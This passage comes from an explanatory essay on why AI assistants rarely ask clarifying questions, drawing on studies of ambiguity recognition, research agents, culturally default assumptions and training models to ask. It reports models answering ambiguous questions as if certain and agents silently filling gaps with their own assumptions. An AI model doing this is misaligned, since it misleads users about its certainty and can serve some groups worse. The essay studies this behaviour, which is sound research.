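*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested separately whether models recognise ambiguity and whether they ask about it. It used ten models, mostly from 2024 or earlier, and 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60 to 80 per cent of the ambiguous ones, though they also called many clear questions ambiguous. When asked to answer the questions, they nearly always answered directly. Even the models that asked most often included a clarifying question in only about 5 per cent of their replies to ambiguous questions. The instruction to answer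 probably discouraged questions, but the gap still shows that a model can answer as if it were certain when it is not.

Recent research agents, which search the web and write long reports, also tend to fill gaps themselves. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed details from research questions and gave the questions to three agents, including GPT-5.4 with search tools. The agents' most common response was to answer without noticing the gap. Agents that did notice it usually stated an assumption and continued, and in three of four conditions their reports lost more quality than the reports of agents that hadn't noticed. When details were missing, the agents' search queries used fewer words from the user's question and, in most cases, more words that came from neither the question nor the documents they had found. Wen and colleagues interpret this as greater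 reliance on what the models learned in training. However, removing users' stated preferences, such as the criteria for a comparison, did less harm than removing the scope or technical terms.

Asking few questions is not a fault in itself. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that people, too, seldom ask for clarification when language is ambiguous, and that models trained to reason asked more readily than other models.

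These studies don't compare groups of users, and no published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure whether assistants ask or defer less often with people from some groups or cultures than others. The nearest evidence concerns what assistants assume. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, gave seven models 60 short prompts on subjects such as unemployment insurance without naming a country. When told to give a single answer, the models applied US rules in 74.5 per cent of replies to English prompts and Chinese rules in 53.3 per cent of replies to Chinese prompts. Without that instruction, replies in English were often general or compared several countries. The researchers recorded which country's rules each reply used but not whether it asked where the user lived, so the study can't show whether the models ask some users more often than others.

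A wrong guess may also harm some groups more than others. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026) tested models on questions about images and found that spelling out what users had left unsaid raised scores by 7.8 to 21.7 points in Korean but only 3.2 to 6.6 points in English. This suggests Korean speakers had more to gain from a clarifying question, though the study did not test whether models asked one.

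The idea that narrow data makes assistants ask fewer questions is therefore a prediction from theory. Su and Cardie's results suggest that correcting the data might not make assistants ask many more, because the models they tested already recognised that many questions were ambiguous and answered them anyway.

### A mixed default is not uncertainty

Matching a population's distribution of answers, one of the three targets of pluralism, does not by itself give an assistant a reason to ask. Suppose a developer composes a corpus that matches the true split of 70 to 30, and training preserves it. The assistant might then accept the job offer for a randomly chosen 70 per cent of people and do nothing for the rest. It would get −1.4 on average, which is worse than never accepting and far below the 5 it would get by asking. It might instead blend the views, such as by accepting with a delayed start,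 which could disappoint both the people who want to leave now and those who want to stay.

A mixed default contains useful information, because a developer could sample several answers and have the assistant ask when they conflict and the stakes are high. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes keeping a set of reward models whose disagreements match those of the annotators, which could help in the same way. Either way, developers would have to add a rule for when to ask.

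The rule would also need to distinguish a population whose members disagree from one whose members are each undecided, which pooled choices can't do. One question is enough if people differ but each knows what they want, but it might not produce a stable answer if each person is torn. *What Don't I Know About User's Preferences?* (An, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction for home assistants, though it reports no experiments. It suggests asking when a prediction rests on data about other people, and not asking repeatedly when the person's own choices vary. If several people are affected, a conflict between their known wishes is a separate problem from not knowing what one of them wants.

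Developers can train the asking itself. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define the value of a question a, given the conversation so far h, as

$$V(a\mid h)=\mathbb E_{o\mid h,a}\Big[\max_y\mathbb E[U(y)\mid h,a,o]\Big]-\max_y\mathbb E[U(y)\mid h]$$

Here o is the person's answer and U(y) is the value of outcome y to them. The formula compares the best expected outcome with the answer to the best one without it. In the job example, the question is worth 7 at 70 per cent type A and 1.5 at 95 per cent, before subtracting 2 for asking.

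The researchers hid details from descriptions of images and trained a small Qwen model to recover them by questioning simulated users who knew the details. The reward was the share of hidden details recovered. In a study with 76 people, the training helped users match reference images more closely, with fewer questions and in less time. Requests for images are much simpler than family decisions, but the result shows that a model can get better at asking questions without any change to its pretraining text.

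Ordinary preference data could teach the opposite, even with a perfectly representative pool, because comparisons don't record how much a choice matters, as in the Pell Grant example. If annotators judged the job example by their own interests, an assistant that asks first would lose by 70 to 30 to one that accepts at once, although asking is worth 7 more on average. Tuning on these votes would make the assistant ask less often. This result depends on the example's numbers, and real annotators may value a question they would not need themselves. Su and Cardie also attribute the shortage of questions to training rewards, but did not test this.

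M R and colleagues avoid the vote by basing the reward on the outcome for each simulated user, but their method still depends on which users are simulated. If 95 per cent of the simulated eldest children wanted the job and each question reduced the reward, the assistant would learn to accept without asking.
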